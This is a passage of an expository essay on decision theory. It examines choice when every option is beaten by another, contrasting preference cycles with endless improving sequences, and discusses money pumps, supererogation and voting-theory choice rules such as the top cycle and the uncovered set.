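# Choosing when every option is beaten by another without end

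## What does it mean for every option to be beaten by another?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Its most familiar advice is to take the best one, and much of economics and moral philosophy starts from there. This advice assumes that a best option exists. In some situations none does, because for every option there is a better one available. The agent still has to do something, but it can't follow the advice.

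Three options are enough for every option to be beaten by another. Suppose someone must rent one of three flats. She cares equally about rent, size and commute, and counts one flat as better than another if it wins on at least two of the three. Flat A has the lowest rent, a middling size and the longest commute. Flat B has a middling rent, the least space and the shortest commute. Flat C has the highest rent, the most space and a middling commute. A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and commute, and C beats A on size and commute, so whichever flat she picks, another beats it. Her rule is majority rule with criteria in place of voters, and Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, lists majority rule among the reasonable-looking principles that can produce such a cycle.

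The other standard case needs infinitely many options. *The Number Choosing Game*, a forum post arguing that no perfectly rational agent could exist, describes what can be called the number-naming game. The agent names any single finite number x, receives x units of utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the agent, as the agent judges it), and the game ends. Long numbers take time to say, so the rules compensate the agent for any utility lost by speaking, but an agent who never stops speaking receives nothing. Whatever x the agent names, x + 1 would have been better. The payoff can also benefit other people. Muñoz's *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation* reports a version by the philosopher Christoph Fehige in which a man relieves n people of starvation by saying the number n.

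### Better, best and maximal

The basic relation is "at least as good as". One option is better than another, or beats it, when the first is at least as good as the second but the second is not at least as good as the first. A best option is at least as good as every other available option. A maximal option is one that no available option beats.

An option can be maximal without being best only if it can't be compared with some other option. Jitendranath's example is Sophie's Choice, in which a camp guard tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she must say which. Intuitively, neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good, so both are maximal and neither is best. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, and he defends taking a maximal option in such cases. Jitendranath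 objects that this would give Sophie a rationally justified answer, even though her predicament is about as clear an example of a hard choice as there is. That dispute is about options that can't be compared, whereas in the flats example and the number-naming game every pair of options can be compared and there is still no maximal option.

Betterness is transitive if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. A cycle is a finite set of options in which each loses to the next and the last loses to the first. The three flats form a cycle in the order A, C, B. Betterness is acyclic if there are no cycles. An endless improving sequence consists of infinitely many options, each better than the one before, with no last member.

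Transitivity rules out cycles, because following one all the way round would make an option better than itself. Muñoz notes that the absence of cycles does not guarantee transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, but A and C are equally good, transitivity fails, yet there is no cycle and A is still maximal. Philosophers dispute whether betterness itself, as opposed to somebody's preferences or the outcome of a vote, can ever be cyclic. The best-known argument that it can is the Spectrum Argument, which Muñoz takes seriously but whose conclusion Muñoz doubts.

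### Why a finite menu without a cycle has a top

The economist Amartya Sen gave a short proof that every finite menu has a maximal option if betterness is acyclic.

We can start at any option and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one, stopping only at a maximal option, which is one that nothing beats. If this walk returned to an option it had already left, there would be a cycle, with each option losing to the next and the last losing to the first. There are no cycles, so the walk never visits an option twice. On a menu of n options, it must therefore reach a maximal option in at most n − 1 moves.

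If every pair of options can also be compared, that maximal option is best, meaning it is at least as good as every other option. If it were not at least as good as some rival, the rival would be at least as good as it and would therefore beat it, which is impossible because no option beats a maximal one.

A menu can contain a cycle and still have a maximal option. If a fourth flat beats A, B and C, the tenant has an obvious choice even though the other three still form a cycle. If that flat goes off the market, no maximal option remains. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) states that when any finite set of alternatives may turn out to be the feasible one, acyclic strict preference is both necessary and sufficient for every such set to have a maximal option.

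### Return or run on

The proof used the size of the menu only at the end, to show that the walk stops. If a menu has no maximal option, whatever its size, every option on it loses to another, so the walk always has a next step and never ends. (Choosing infinitely many steps in sequence requires a weak, widely accepted form of the axiom of choice.) If the walk ever returns to an option it has left, the options on that loop form a cycle. Otherwise, it passes through infinitely many different options, each better than the one before, which form an endless improving sequence.

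The flats must be a case of return, since an agent with only three options will run out of new ones. In the number-naming game, the agent must run on, because "greater than" is transitive among numbers and moving only to greater numbers never leads back to an earlier one. Some menus allow both. Suppose an agent names a number and also picks one of the three flats, and the flat matters only when the numbers are tied. An agent at the number 7 can move from flat to flat for ever or go to 8, and the same is true at every other number.

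Like a cycle, an endless sequence of better and better options doesn't prove that there is no best option. Suppose the number-naming game also offered one prize better than any finite amount of utility. The numbers would still improve without end, but the prize would be the best option, and the agent should take it.

### Sequences with a ceiling and sequences without

When every option is beaten by another, the utilities may or may not have an upper bound. Suppose option n has utility n/(n + 1), so that the options are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each option beats the one before, and the utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so 1 is an unattained upper bound. In the number-naming game, option n has utility n, so there is no upper bound.

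In practice, the two cases differ in how much an agent gives up by stopping. With the ceiling, an agent who stops at option 99 has 0.99 and could have gained less than 0.01 more, however far it went on. In the number-naming game, an agent who stops at 99 could have gained any finite amount more by naming a larger number, and the same is true of an agent who stops at a billion.

Both forum posts that discuss the game also give a version with a ceiling. In *The Number Choosing Game*, the agent may name any number below 100. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, the agent names a real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r, so halving r is always an improvement. The latter post concludes that the lack of a maximum comes from which options are available, not from the size of the rewards. This is right about whether a best option exists, but the post doesn't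 discuss how differently an agent who stops somewhere fares in the versions with and without a ceiling.

The utilities n and n/(n + 1) put the options in the same order, but only the second has a ceiling, so a ranking alone doesn't determine whether there is one. The distinction requires utilities whose differences are meaningful, which decision theorists usually get from choices between gambles. If option n has utility n, an even chance of option 1 or option 3 is worth exactly as much as option 2 for certain. If it has utility n/(n + 1), the gamble is worth 0.625 and option 2 is worth about 0.667, so the agent takes option 2. Whether an endless sequence has a ceiling therefore depends on how the agent weighs risks as well as on how it ranks the options.

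### One choice or a series of them

So far the agent has chosen once from a whole menu, but the same options can also come up one step at a time. In another game from the forum post that supplied the rules for naming numbers, the agent starts with 100 units of utility and may flip a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its utility and tails reduces it to zero. Each flip multiplies the expected utility by 3/2, so a plan to flip n times has an expected utility of 100 × (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases.

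If the agent must fix n beforehand, this is the number-naming game with different payoffs. The agent makes a single choice from an endless menu, where every n can be beaten but leaves some chance of a prize. If the agent instead decides after each flip whether to flip again, it faces a series of small choices. Until tails comes up, one more flip always has a higher expected value than stopping. An agent that acts on that comparison every time never stops voluntarily, so it loses everything with probability 1. Taking the better of two options at each step therefore leads the agent to always flip again, which was never one of the good plans on the endless menu.

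In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that when there are infinitely many decisions, whether they are made together or one after another can be "the difference between riches and ruin". Their puzzles, including Satan's apple, involve series of choices in which every step looks sensible. It also matters whether the flats are offered once or repeatedly. Someone who chooses once ends up with a flat that another one beats, while someone who can keep swapping for a better flat never has a reason to stop.

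### When an infinite menu has a maximum

Many infinite menus have a best option. A cook salting a soup can choose from a continuum of amounts and still, in principle, pick the best one. A theorem of elementary analysis guarantees that a best option exists whenever the utility function is continuous and the set of options is non-empty and compact.

Continuity means that small changes in the option make only small changes in utility. A set of real numbers is compact when it contains every point that its members get arbitrarily close to and lies between two finite bounds. The interval [0,1], which contains every number from 0 to 1 including both ends, is compact. The interval (0,1), which leaves out the ends, fails the first requirement, and the set of all natural numbers fails the second. If the utility of x is x, the best option in [0,1] is 1, but (0,1) has no best option because its members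 get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

Utility must also be continuous to guarantee a best option. Muñoz retells a case by Blake Barley that shows why. An agent can set a dial to any number from 0 to 1. Both 0 and 1 bring disaster, and between them, higher settings have better results. The menu [0,1] is compact, but utility rises as the dial approaches 1 and collapses at 1. The agent therefore has no best setting, and the instruction to choose the best option does not help it avoid even the two disastrous ones.

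Some agents have rankings that no utility function represents, for instance because their preferences are acyclic but not transitive. A more general theorem covers many of them. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) credit it to Bergstrom in 1975 and Walker in 1977. *Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri 2021) attributes it to several people and mentions it alongside an older result for transitive rankings, which Alexander Doniphan Wallace proved in 1945. The theorem has two conditions. Betterness must be acyclic, and if x beats y, then x must also beat every option close enough to y. Any non-empty compact menu then has a maximal option. Roughly, if every option lost to something, compactness would ensure that some finite set of options together beat everything on the menu, and by Sen's result for finite menus that set would contain a cycle. Barley's dial violates the second condition,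 since a setting of 0.9 beats 1 but loses to 0.999.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If utility on (0,1) peaks at 1/2, there is a best option even though the set lacks its endpoints. The theorem is useful because it covers every compact menu at once, which, as Quartieri explains, is what economists want when prices and incomes vary. A shopper with a fixed income who faces positive prices for everything has a compact set of affordable baskets, so if her preferences meet the conditions, she has a maximal basket. If one price falls to zero, the set becomes unbounded in that direction. For a shopper who always wants more of the free good, every basket is then beaten by another, as in the number-naming game.

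## Are a cycle and an endless improvement the same problem?

The tenant with three flats and the agent who must name a number seem to face the same difficulty. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) states the usual advice as a rule that permits an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it. This rule permits none of the flats and none of the numbers.

The case for treating a cycle and an endless improvement as the same problem is that philosophers describe cycles in terms that also fit the endless case. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, writes of "dead ends" in decision-making. Anyone who ranks three options in a circle and refuses to choose an option that is worse than another has ruled out all three. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes a "deliberative crisis", in which there may be a better alternative to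 anything we choose. Both descriptions still hold if the options are instead the whole numbers, with larger numbers ranked as better.

The case for treating a cycle and an endless improvement as different problems starts from what happens when the agent tries to do better. Muñoz makes this case by asking what it takes for an act to go beyond the call of duty.

### Twenty-six charities

In Muñoz's Charity Case, someone must donate $20 to one of 26 charities, A to Z. Giving to A is better than giving to B, which is better than giving to C, and so on through the alphabet, but giving to Z is better than giving to A.

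Muñoz builds this circle with the Spectrum Argument, which the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed. Charity Z gives 260 units of good to each of 10 people. Charity Y gives 250 units to each of 20 people. Y seems better, since it nearly doubles the total and each person gets only a little less. Each further step towards A is supposed to follow the same pattern, with more people, slightly less for each and a bigger total. The last charity, A, gives 10 units to each of 260 people. Many people think it is better to help a few people enormously than to help many people very little, so Z seems better than A, which completes the circle.

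These numbers don't quite work. Charities Z and A both produce 2,600 units. If each step adds ten people and takes ten units from the benefit each person gets, the total rises to 18,200 at Charity N, stays there at M and then falls all the way to A, so the later steps can't be justified by a bigger total. The argument works again if the number of people triples at each step instead. But Charity A then helps about 8.5 trillion people, and the judgement that completes the cycle becomes more demanding, because 2,600 units shared by ten people must now outweigh some 85 trillion units spread at ten per person.

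Voorhoeve doubts that we can trust such judgements, because psychological research shows that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm. But Voorhoeve also offers those who do trust them a way to keep betterness transitive. Suppose that small claims count only when nobody has a vastly stronger one. Sparing several billion people a very slight impairment may then be better than sparing 10,000 a considerable one, when those are the only options. If we could instead cure one young person of a terminal illness, the billions' claims would no longer count. Sparing the billions when their claims count is then a different option from sparing them when their claims don't, and once the two are labelled separately, the judgements no longer form a cycle.

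Nebel argues against the circle itself, using a version of the argument about pain. It begins with one year of excruciating agony, followed by two years of slightly milder pain, then four, and so on up to 2²⁵ years (about 34 million) of something like a hangnail. Each option seems better than the next, yet the last seems better than the first. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every option and assumes that this makes the first one neutral overall. The fourth option, with eight years of terrible pain, is still bad. Anything worse than something bad is also bad, so every later option is bad, including the last. But the first option is supposedly worse than the last, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral. Nebel concludes that we must reject at least one of the comparisons in the circle, and tentatively suggests that the argument about pain is a sorites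 paradox, like the one about removing grains from a heap.

An endless improving sequence doesn't depend on judgements of this kind. If more utility is better than less, the number-naming game already provides one.

### A dial with no lowest setting

Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good but goes beyond what duty requires, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Muñoz examines two standard definitions, and giving the kidney meets both. Each requires the act to be permissible. The better-than definition also requires it to be better than some permissible alternative. The minimum definition instead requires it to be incompatible with the moral minimum, roughly the least good that one may permissibly do.

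The definitions give different results for the Tradeoff Dial, which an agent can set to any number above 0 and up to 1. Setting it to x gives the agent x days of quite serious pain and spares a stranger, Ingrid, 2x days of even worse pain. Every setting is permissible, since the agent has a right not to take on more pain. Higher settings are better, and for every setting there is a lower one. Muñoz therefore judges every setting supererogatory, which is also the result under the better-than definition. Under the minimum definition, no setting is supererogatory, because there is no least good setting for the others to exceed.

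The better-than definition fails in the charities case. Muñoz's intuition is that no particular gift goes beyond duty, but under this definition all 26 gifts are supererogatory, because each is better than one of its neighbours. The minimum definition gives the right answer this time, since under it none of the gifts are supererogatory.

Muñoz explains the difference by following a donor who keeps switching to a better charity. She starts with Z, switches to Y, then to X, and so on. After 25 improvements she arrives at A, which is worse than Z, so one more improvement takes her back to where she started. This can't happen on an endless ascent, where betterness is transitive and so every later option is better than every earlier one.

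The Tradeoff Dial has a best setting, 1, but no worst one, so it is not itself an endless ascent. The number-naming game has a worst option but no best one if the agent must name a positive whole number. If each number is a permissible amount of good to do for others, then naming 1 is the minimum, naming any higher number exceeds it, and the two definitions agree. They therefore conflict on the dial because it has no worst setting. Removing the setting 1 from the dial makes the comparison with a cycle fairer. The dial then has no best or worst setting, just as the circle of charities has no best or worst gift, and each definition gives the same verdicts as before. The remaining difference is that repeated improvement on the dial always leaves Ingrid better off than she was at the start.

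Muñoz's repair, called "Big Picture", keeps the better-than definition and adds a comparison with the rest of the menu. Suppose a permissible option X beats a permissible option Y. X is supererogatory if it also does at least as well as Y against everything else, meaning that X beats everything Y beats, and anything that beats X also beats Y. On the dial, 0.6 passes this test against 0.5. In a circle of three charities, every gift fails. A beats B, for example, but fails the test because B beats C and A does not. With all 26 charities, the result depends on how charities that aren't neighbours compare. If neither charity is better in any of those pairs, no gift passes.

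A simpler repair would say that beating an option never counts if both options belong to the same cycle. Muñoz rejects this because of another option, A+, which is giving to A and also volunteering a little for it. A+ beats A but loses to Z, so it joins the cycle, yet it seems to go beyond duty. "Big Picture" can allow this because A+ does at least as well as A against every other option. Muñoz accepts the odd result that A+ is supererogatory while Z, which is better than A+, is not.

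An objection published in 2023 is that the repair identifies which acts are supererogatory but doesn't measure how far they go beyond duty. Suppose two dials have the same pains and benefits, but the settings run down towards 0 on the first and towards 0.3 on the second, and neither dial reaches its limit. On either dial, choosing 0.5 gives the agent half a day of pain and spares Ingrid a full day. It seems more generous on the first dial because there the agent could permissibly have chosen 0.1. "Big Picture" can't account for this because it compares options only within a single menu. One remedy is to measure how far each choice is above its dial's limit, so that 0.5 is 0.5 above the limit on the first dial and 0.2 above it on the second. This remedy would not work for the charities, because they form a cycle and have no limit to measure from.

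### Cutting the menu down

Limiting the menu to finitely many options removes an endless improvement but not necessarily a cycle. If the agent may name any whole number up to 1,000, the best option is 1,000. Any other cap also leaves a best option, since a finite set of numbers always has a greatest member. There are only three flats, but none of them is best. In the combined game, where the agent names a number and also picks a flat, a cap of 1,000 ends the improvement, but the three options that pair 1,000 with a flat still beat one another in a cycle.

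Removing options can break a cycle, but only if at least one of them is in the cycle, and the best remaining option depends on which one is removed. Without flat A the best is B, without B it is C, and without C it is A. In the number-naming game, the answer also depends on the cap, but a higher cap always gives a better result. The agent therefore knows she would prefer a higher cap, while the tenant has no similar reason to prefer removing one flat rather than another.

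Sen's result implies that if an agent can consider only finitely many options and finds that every option loses to another, its menu must contain a cycle.

### Charging for each upgrade

Now suppose the agent pays 0.01 units of utility each time she moves to a better option. Let option n have utility 1 − 1/n, and let her start at option 1, which is worth 0. Moving from n to n + 1 gains her

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)).

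The move from 9 to 10 gains 1/90, or about 0.0111, which is more than the fee. The move from 10 to 11 gains 1/110, or about 0.0091, which is less. She therefore stops at option 10 with a utility of 0.9 minus nine fees, or 0.81, which is the most she can get. If the fee falls to 0.0001, she stops at option 100 with 0.9801. Any positive fee gives her a best place to stop, because the total gain from moving is always less than 1 and the fees eventually add up to more than that.

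If option n has utility n instead, every move gains 1 and costs 0.01. After k moves the agent has 1 + 0.99k, so each move leaves her better off. The fee, which settles the choice when there is a ceiling, makes almost no difference here. In this respect, endless ascents with and without a ceiling differ from each other as much as either differs from a cycle.

The tenant can also pay for upgrades. If each swap seems to her worth more than a fee of 0.01, she pays to move from flat A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A. She is then back in flat A, 0.03 poorer, with the same reason to start again.

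The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey published the first example of a money pump in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay, but she prefers C to A because the larger difference in pay outweighs rank. The dean charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. She ends up with the contract she started with and has paid $60.

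A professor who knows the dean's plan can avoid this. Suppose only the last swap costs money. She foresees that if she held B, she would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus $20. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works even on her. The dean first offers to leave her alone with A for $20. If she refuses, the dean offers B, and if she refuses that, C. Accepting any offer ends the matter, and refusing all three lets her keep A for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay the dean would therefore get her B, and she prefers A minus $20 to B. So she pays $20 to keep A, even though she could have kept it for free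 by refusing all three offers.

Not everyone accepts that this makes cyclic preferences irrational. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, objects that the pump works only on someone willing to put a price on each swap, which is a further assumption about her preferences. Mongin also argues that someone who looks even one step ahead might pay nothing. The 2020 pump works on someone who looks ahead, but still only if the professor puts a price on A.

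The pump shows that a person with cyclic preferences can lose money, whereas Rachels and Temkin argue that betterness itself can be cyclic. If they are right, losing money by acting on this truth doesn't make it false. Someone who believes in cyclic betterness also need not prefer the better option in every pair. This answer seems sound, but it means that betterness no longer tells the agent what to choose, which was the crisis Nebel described.

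An agent facing an endless ascent loses out in a different way, because whatever number she names, she gives up a larger sum that she could certainly have had. But as Gustafsson points out, this doesn't mean that anyone can exploit her. Some endless series of offers seem to ruin agents with faultless preferences, as intransitive preferences can, but Gustafsson argues that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer.

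### Giving the options scores

Another difference is that we can give each option in the number-naming game a numerical score so that the better option in every pair has the higher score, since each number can be its own score. We can't do this for a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

The failure can occur even when the options are clearly defined and measured with numbers. Mongin borrows an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer cares more about a job candidate's intelligence than about experience. The intelligence test is imprecise, so the employer ignores differences of three points or less and goes by years of experience instead. A candidate with 115 points and seven years beats one with 117 points and three years, who beats one with 120 points and no experience. But the candidate with 120 points beats the one with 115, because five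 points is too large a difference to ignore. Neither part of the employer's rule looks irrational, yet no overall score can reproduce all three choices.

Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* that some moral ideals are essentially comparative, meaning that how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with. If so, an outcome need not keep the same score from one comparison to the next.

If the options have scores with a ceiling, an agent can work out how much she gives up by stopping below it. The tenant has no scores from which to work this out. She could count how many of the other flats each one beats, as some rules for choosing from cycles do, but each flat beats exactly one, so all three would tie.

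### The likeness that survives

In both a cycle and an endless improvement, an agent who must choose once from the whole menu, with no fees, ends up with an option that another one beats. If she may keep revising her choice for free, she never settles.

This likeness is a problem for one argument against cyclic preferences. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses a version of the money pump without trades, which Gustafsson put forward in 2013. The professor must choose one of the three contracts, and she will prefer another to whichever she picks. This is supposed to show that her preferences are defective. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He prefers mountaineering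 to home only because staying at home would then look cowardly. Offered all three, he may happily go to Rome, which would look cultured.

The number-naming game suggests a simpler reply. An agent who prefers more utility to less will also prefer another option to whichever she picks, and there is nothing defective about wanting more. So the lack of a satisfying choice isn't enough to condemn a set of preferences. In his later book, Gustafsson accepts that infinite cases can force an agent with clearly rational preferences to give up a sure benefit, and he bases his case against cycles on exploitation instead.

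## Do rules for choosing from a cycle work on an endless sequence?

Even if a cycle in her preferences doesn't make her irrational, the tenant with three flats still has to pick one. Voting theory offers some help. Majority rule can put candidates in a cycle even when every voter's own ranking is transitive, and since somebody has to win, scholars have proposed many rules for choosing from a cycle. Most of these rules depend only on which option beats which, so an agent who must name a number can try them too.

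### Five rules on two menus

*The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, by Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, compares several of these rules. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan, 2011) studies in detail another family, based on a relation called covering, where x covers y if x beats y and everything that beats x also beats y. The table applies five rules to the flats, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and to the positive whole numbers, where the larger number wins.

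| Rule | What it selects | Three flats | Whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Every option from which a chain of "at least as good as" steps leads to each of the others | A, B and C | Nothing |
| Smith set | The smallest non-empty set whose members all beat everything outside it | A, B and C | No such set |
| Schwartz set | All members of the minimal non-empty sets that lose to nothing outside them | A, B and C | Nothing |
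| Uncovered set | Every option that no other option covers | A, B and C | Nothing |
| Stable set | A set in which no member beats another and some member beats each outside option | No such set | No such set |

The top cycle consists of the best options under the transitive closure, the relation that holds between two options when a chain leads from the first to the second, with each option beating the next. Flat A loses to C, but A beats B and B beats C, so a chain leads from A back to C and A belongs to the top cycle. The number 7 loses to 8, and every chain from 7 leads only to smaller numbers. No chain leads from 7 back to 8, so 7 doesn't belong to the top cycle, and neither does any other number, for the same reason.

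The Smith set is the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. For the flats, it is the whole menu. Leaving out C fails because A doesn't beat C, and every other omission fails in a similar way. Among the numbers, a set whose members beat everything outside it must contain every number above its smallest member. The numbers from 8 upwards form such a set, but so do the numbers from 9 upwards, and there is no smallest one. Brandt and colleagues use this example to explain why their definition relies on a finite menu. The Schwartz set, which Thomas Schwartz proposed, can differ from the Smith set only when some pairs are tied or unranked. Here the candidate sets are the same and none is minimal, so the Schwartz set is empty.

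Flat A beats B but doesn't cover it, because C beats A and does not beat B. The number 8 covers 7, since every number that beats 8 also beats 7. Duggan gives an equivalent test. In its simplest form, which applies when there are no ties, an option is uncovered if and only if it beats every other option either directly or through one intermediary. All three flats pass this test, but none of the numbers do.

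The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern devised stable sets for a different purpose, but the idea also suits a shortlist from which someone will later draw a winner. No member of a stable set beats another member, and every option outside the set is beaten by at least one member. If every pair is ranked, as with the flats and the numbers, a stable set can have only one member, which must beat everything else. Some cycles with unranked pairs also have stable sets. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, but W and Y are unranked, as are X and Z. Then W and Y form a stable set, and so do X and Z. An agent who picks W from the first set still has an option that Z beats.

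An endless sequence can have stable sets in the same way. If each number beat only the one just before it, and all other pairs were unranked, the even numbers would form one stable set and the odd numbers another. The uncovered set would contain every number, because 9 would beat 8 but not 7, which 8 beats. These two results in the table therefore depend on every larger number beating every smaller one, as happens when the numbers are amounts of utility.

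Some other rules fail on the numbers. To find the Slater set, we reverse as few pairwise verdicts as possible to remove all cycles, then take whatever is unbeaten. Reversing any one verdict is enough for the flats, and each flat is unbeaten under one of the three reversals. The numbers contain no cycle, so no verdicts are reversed and every number is still beaten. The Copeland score, which is an option's wins minus its losses, is zero for every flat. Every number has finitely many wins and infinitely many losses, so the scores can't separate one number from another.

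### When the rules can handle infinity

Rules for choosing from a cycle can also work on an infinite menu. Duggan (2007), in *A systematic approach to the construction of non-empty choice sets*, proved that a version of the top cycle is non-empty on any non-empty compact menu, provided that an option which beats x also beats everything close enough to x. Duggan later showed that the whole menu need not be compact, as long as there is at least one option for which the options at least as good as it form a compact set. The same conditions ensure that some option is uncovered.

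A compact set of whole numbers is a finite one, and infinitely many numbers are at least as good as any given number, so the condition fails. But suppose the menu also contained the three flats, and every flat beat every number. Only A and C would be at least as good as A, so the condition would hold, and the first four rules would select the flats despite the endless sequence below them.

In the combined game, where the agent names a number and picks a flat, the order of importance is reversed, so any option with the number 8 beats every option with the number 7. The first four rules again select nothing. With a cap of 1,000, they select the three options that pair 1,000 with a flat, so they can handle the cycle once something else stops the ascent.

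### Treating the flats as equally good

In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath argues that a cycle does not present a hard choice, a situation where no choice is rationally justified. The agent may treat the members of the top cycle as if they were equally good and pick one arbitrarily.

The argument relies on the principle that if x is a justified choice from some menu, and y is a justified choice when only x and y are available, then y is also a justified choice from the first menu with y added. For example, if a student can see herself choosing economics from among the social sciences, and philosophy over economics, she should also be able to see herself choosing philosophy when it is available alongside all the social sciences.

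Together with the assumption that a best option is always justified, this principle implies that each of the three flats is a justified choice when all are available. B is best if only B and C are available, and A is best if only A and B are. The principle therefore makes A a justified choice when it is added to B and C, even though C beats it. The same steps, starting from other pairs, justify B and C. For larger menus, the argument also uses a principle of Sen's, that an option justified in each of two menus is justified in the two combined.

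A fourth flat makes the principle about adding options look less secure. Suppose flat D is slightly worse than A on rent, size and commute, but still beats B on rent and size. A and C both beat D, and D beats B. The chain from D to B to C to A puts D in the top cycle, so the tenant may treat D as equal to A, even though A is better in every respect. The same principle justifies D, because D beats B and B was already a justified choice from the other three. The student's case seems persuasive because we assume that none of the other social sciences beats philosophy.

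Jitendranath also answers the money pump. Preferences can be tested by whether acting on them costs the agent money or by whether they fit her considered judgements and principles, and cyclic preferences can pass the second test. The money pump would also condemn agents who have a best option to choose. Suppose an agent prefers x to y but is indifferent between y and z and between x and z. Then x and z are both best. Yet she would pay some amount e to swap y for x, then accept e/4 to take z and another e/4 to take y again, which leaves her with y and e/2 poorer. If choosing a best option is rational, being open to exploitation can't be proof of irrationality. A defender of money pumps can reply that choosing x is fine, but the three attitudes together are still faulty because they too violate transitivity.

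Another objection is to the other half of Jitendranath's view, that options which can't be compared do present a hard choice. Sen used the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't rank two haystacks, to defend choosing a maximal option. Since starving is worse than eating from either haystack, the harm of not choosing seems to justify treating them as equals. Jitendranath replies that a donkey which considers this harm has ranked the haystacks as equally good, so it can now compare them. In other cases the harm of not choosing is unknown. A doctor who can't say whether giving an unproven COVID-19 treatment is better than withholding it should look for more evidence. Jitendranath gives the same advice about cycles, so the tenant should first check whether further inquiry would break her cycle.

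### Why the argument stops short of the numbers

Jitendranath assumes a finite menu, but we can still try the principles on the numbers. From the menu 1 to 7, the best choice is 7. Adding 8 makes 8 a justified choice, and adding 9 does the same for 9. However many numbers we add one at a time, the menu stays finite, so this process never shows what to choose from the menu of all the numbers.

Another of Jitendranath's principles makes the gap clearer. It says that if an agent has a justified choice from a menu, and can also choose between that and a new option, then adding the new option doesn't create a hard choice. For example, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis of tuberculosis, and can decide between that and COVID-19 when a nurse suggests it, still has a justified diagnosis. The principle holds each time we add n + 1 to a menu of the numbers up to n. Yet the menu of all the numbers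 may still be a hard choice, even though no single addition creates one.

Now suppose that naming 100 from the full menu were somehow justified. Naming any larger number would then be justified too, but the principle wouldn't support naming 99. Justification spreads only upwards through the numbers, whereas in a cycle it spreads from one justified option to all the others. The argument also doesn't establish which number the justification starts from.

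Treating options as equals is also harder to justify here. A chain of comparisons favours each flat over each of the others, so treating the flats as equals sets aside judgements that already conflict. With the numbers, nothing conflicts with the judgement that 8 is better than 7. An agent who treated 7 and a billion as equally good would be ignoring a difference she has no reason to doubt. As with the haystacks, what the agent would lose by not choosing is a reason to name a number, but it doesn't make the numbers equal.

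### Changing the decision rule and keeping the ranking

Herlitz (2020) argues that unsettled comparisons can produce cycles in which the usual criteria permit no option. One response is to keep the cyclic ranking and change the criteria. This response is strongest when the principles that produce the cycle seem more secure than the requirement to choose an option that no other beats.

Suppose someone thinks one outcome is more just than another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and that otherwise the more equal outcome is more just. Three people could have 4, 8 and 9 units of well-being (outcome A), 5, 9 and 20 (B), or 4, 10 and 8 (C). B is more just than A because everyone gains. A is more just than C because it is more equal, with a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of 0.16 against 0.18. C is more just than B for the same reason, since B's coefficient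 is 0.29. Someone who finds both principles compelling might prefer a new decision rule to giving up either one.

A new rule can still forbid some options. If the tenant must avoid covered options, she can't take flat D, because A covers it, but she may take A, B or C. When only two flats are available, she must still take the one ranked above the other, so if the choice is between A and B, she must take A.

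The rule also gives the tenant some protection against money pumps. While all three flats are available and permissible, she has no reason to pay to swap one for another. The professor who paid $20 to keep contract A is a harder case. In her ranking, A minus $20 loses to A and C and beats B, just as flat D does in the tenant's. With all four outcomes on the menu, A covers A minus $20, so the new rule forbids her to pay, though the top cycle would allow it. But when the dean makes his last offer, only A and C are left, and she ranks C above A. To protect her money, she must keep judging her choices by the original menu.

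Critics can object that the rule permits too much. In a circle of charities, it may permit both giving ten people an enormous benefit and giving trillions a tiny one. A supporter can answer that betterness only narrows the choice and that other moral considerations must decide among the remaining options. This answer works only if some options remain. In the endless sequence, every number is covered, so a rule that forbids covered options forbids them all and leaves the agent no better off than the old rule did.

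*Rational choice*, an essay on means–end rationality, proposes a more permissive test. An agent's choices are rational if no series of them can lead to an outcome that she would have rejected when choosing from all the outcomes at once. Suppose she will take one volt of pain for $2, and then another volt for another $2, but would rather have neither than both. Her preferences form a cycle, but she need not regret the outcome if she would have accepted any of the three at the start. The essay assumes finitely many outcomes, but the test can be extended to the numbers. An agent then passes if she accepts any number from 100 upwards when the menu is endless, takes the largest number when it isn't, and always picks steps that lead to a number she would accept. She would also pass with a million in place of 100, so the test doesn't determine what minimum she should require.

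### Stopping for fear of where the next step leads

*Cognitive Equilibrium* (Vartiainen 2006) shows how someone who thinks ahead can settle on one option in a cycle. In the model, she considers one option at a time and either takes it or replaces it with another. If she never takes one, she gets an outcome worse than any of the options.

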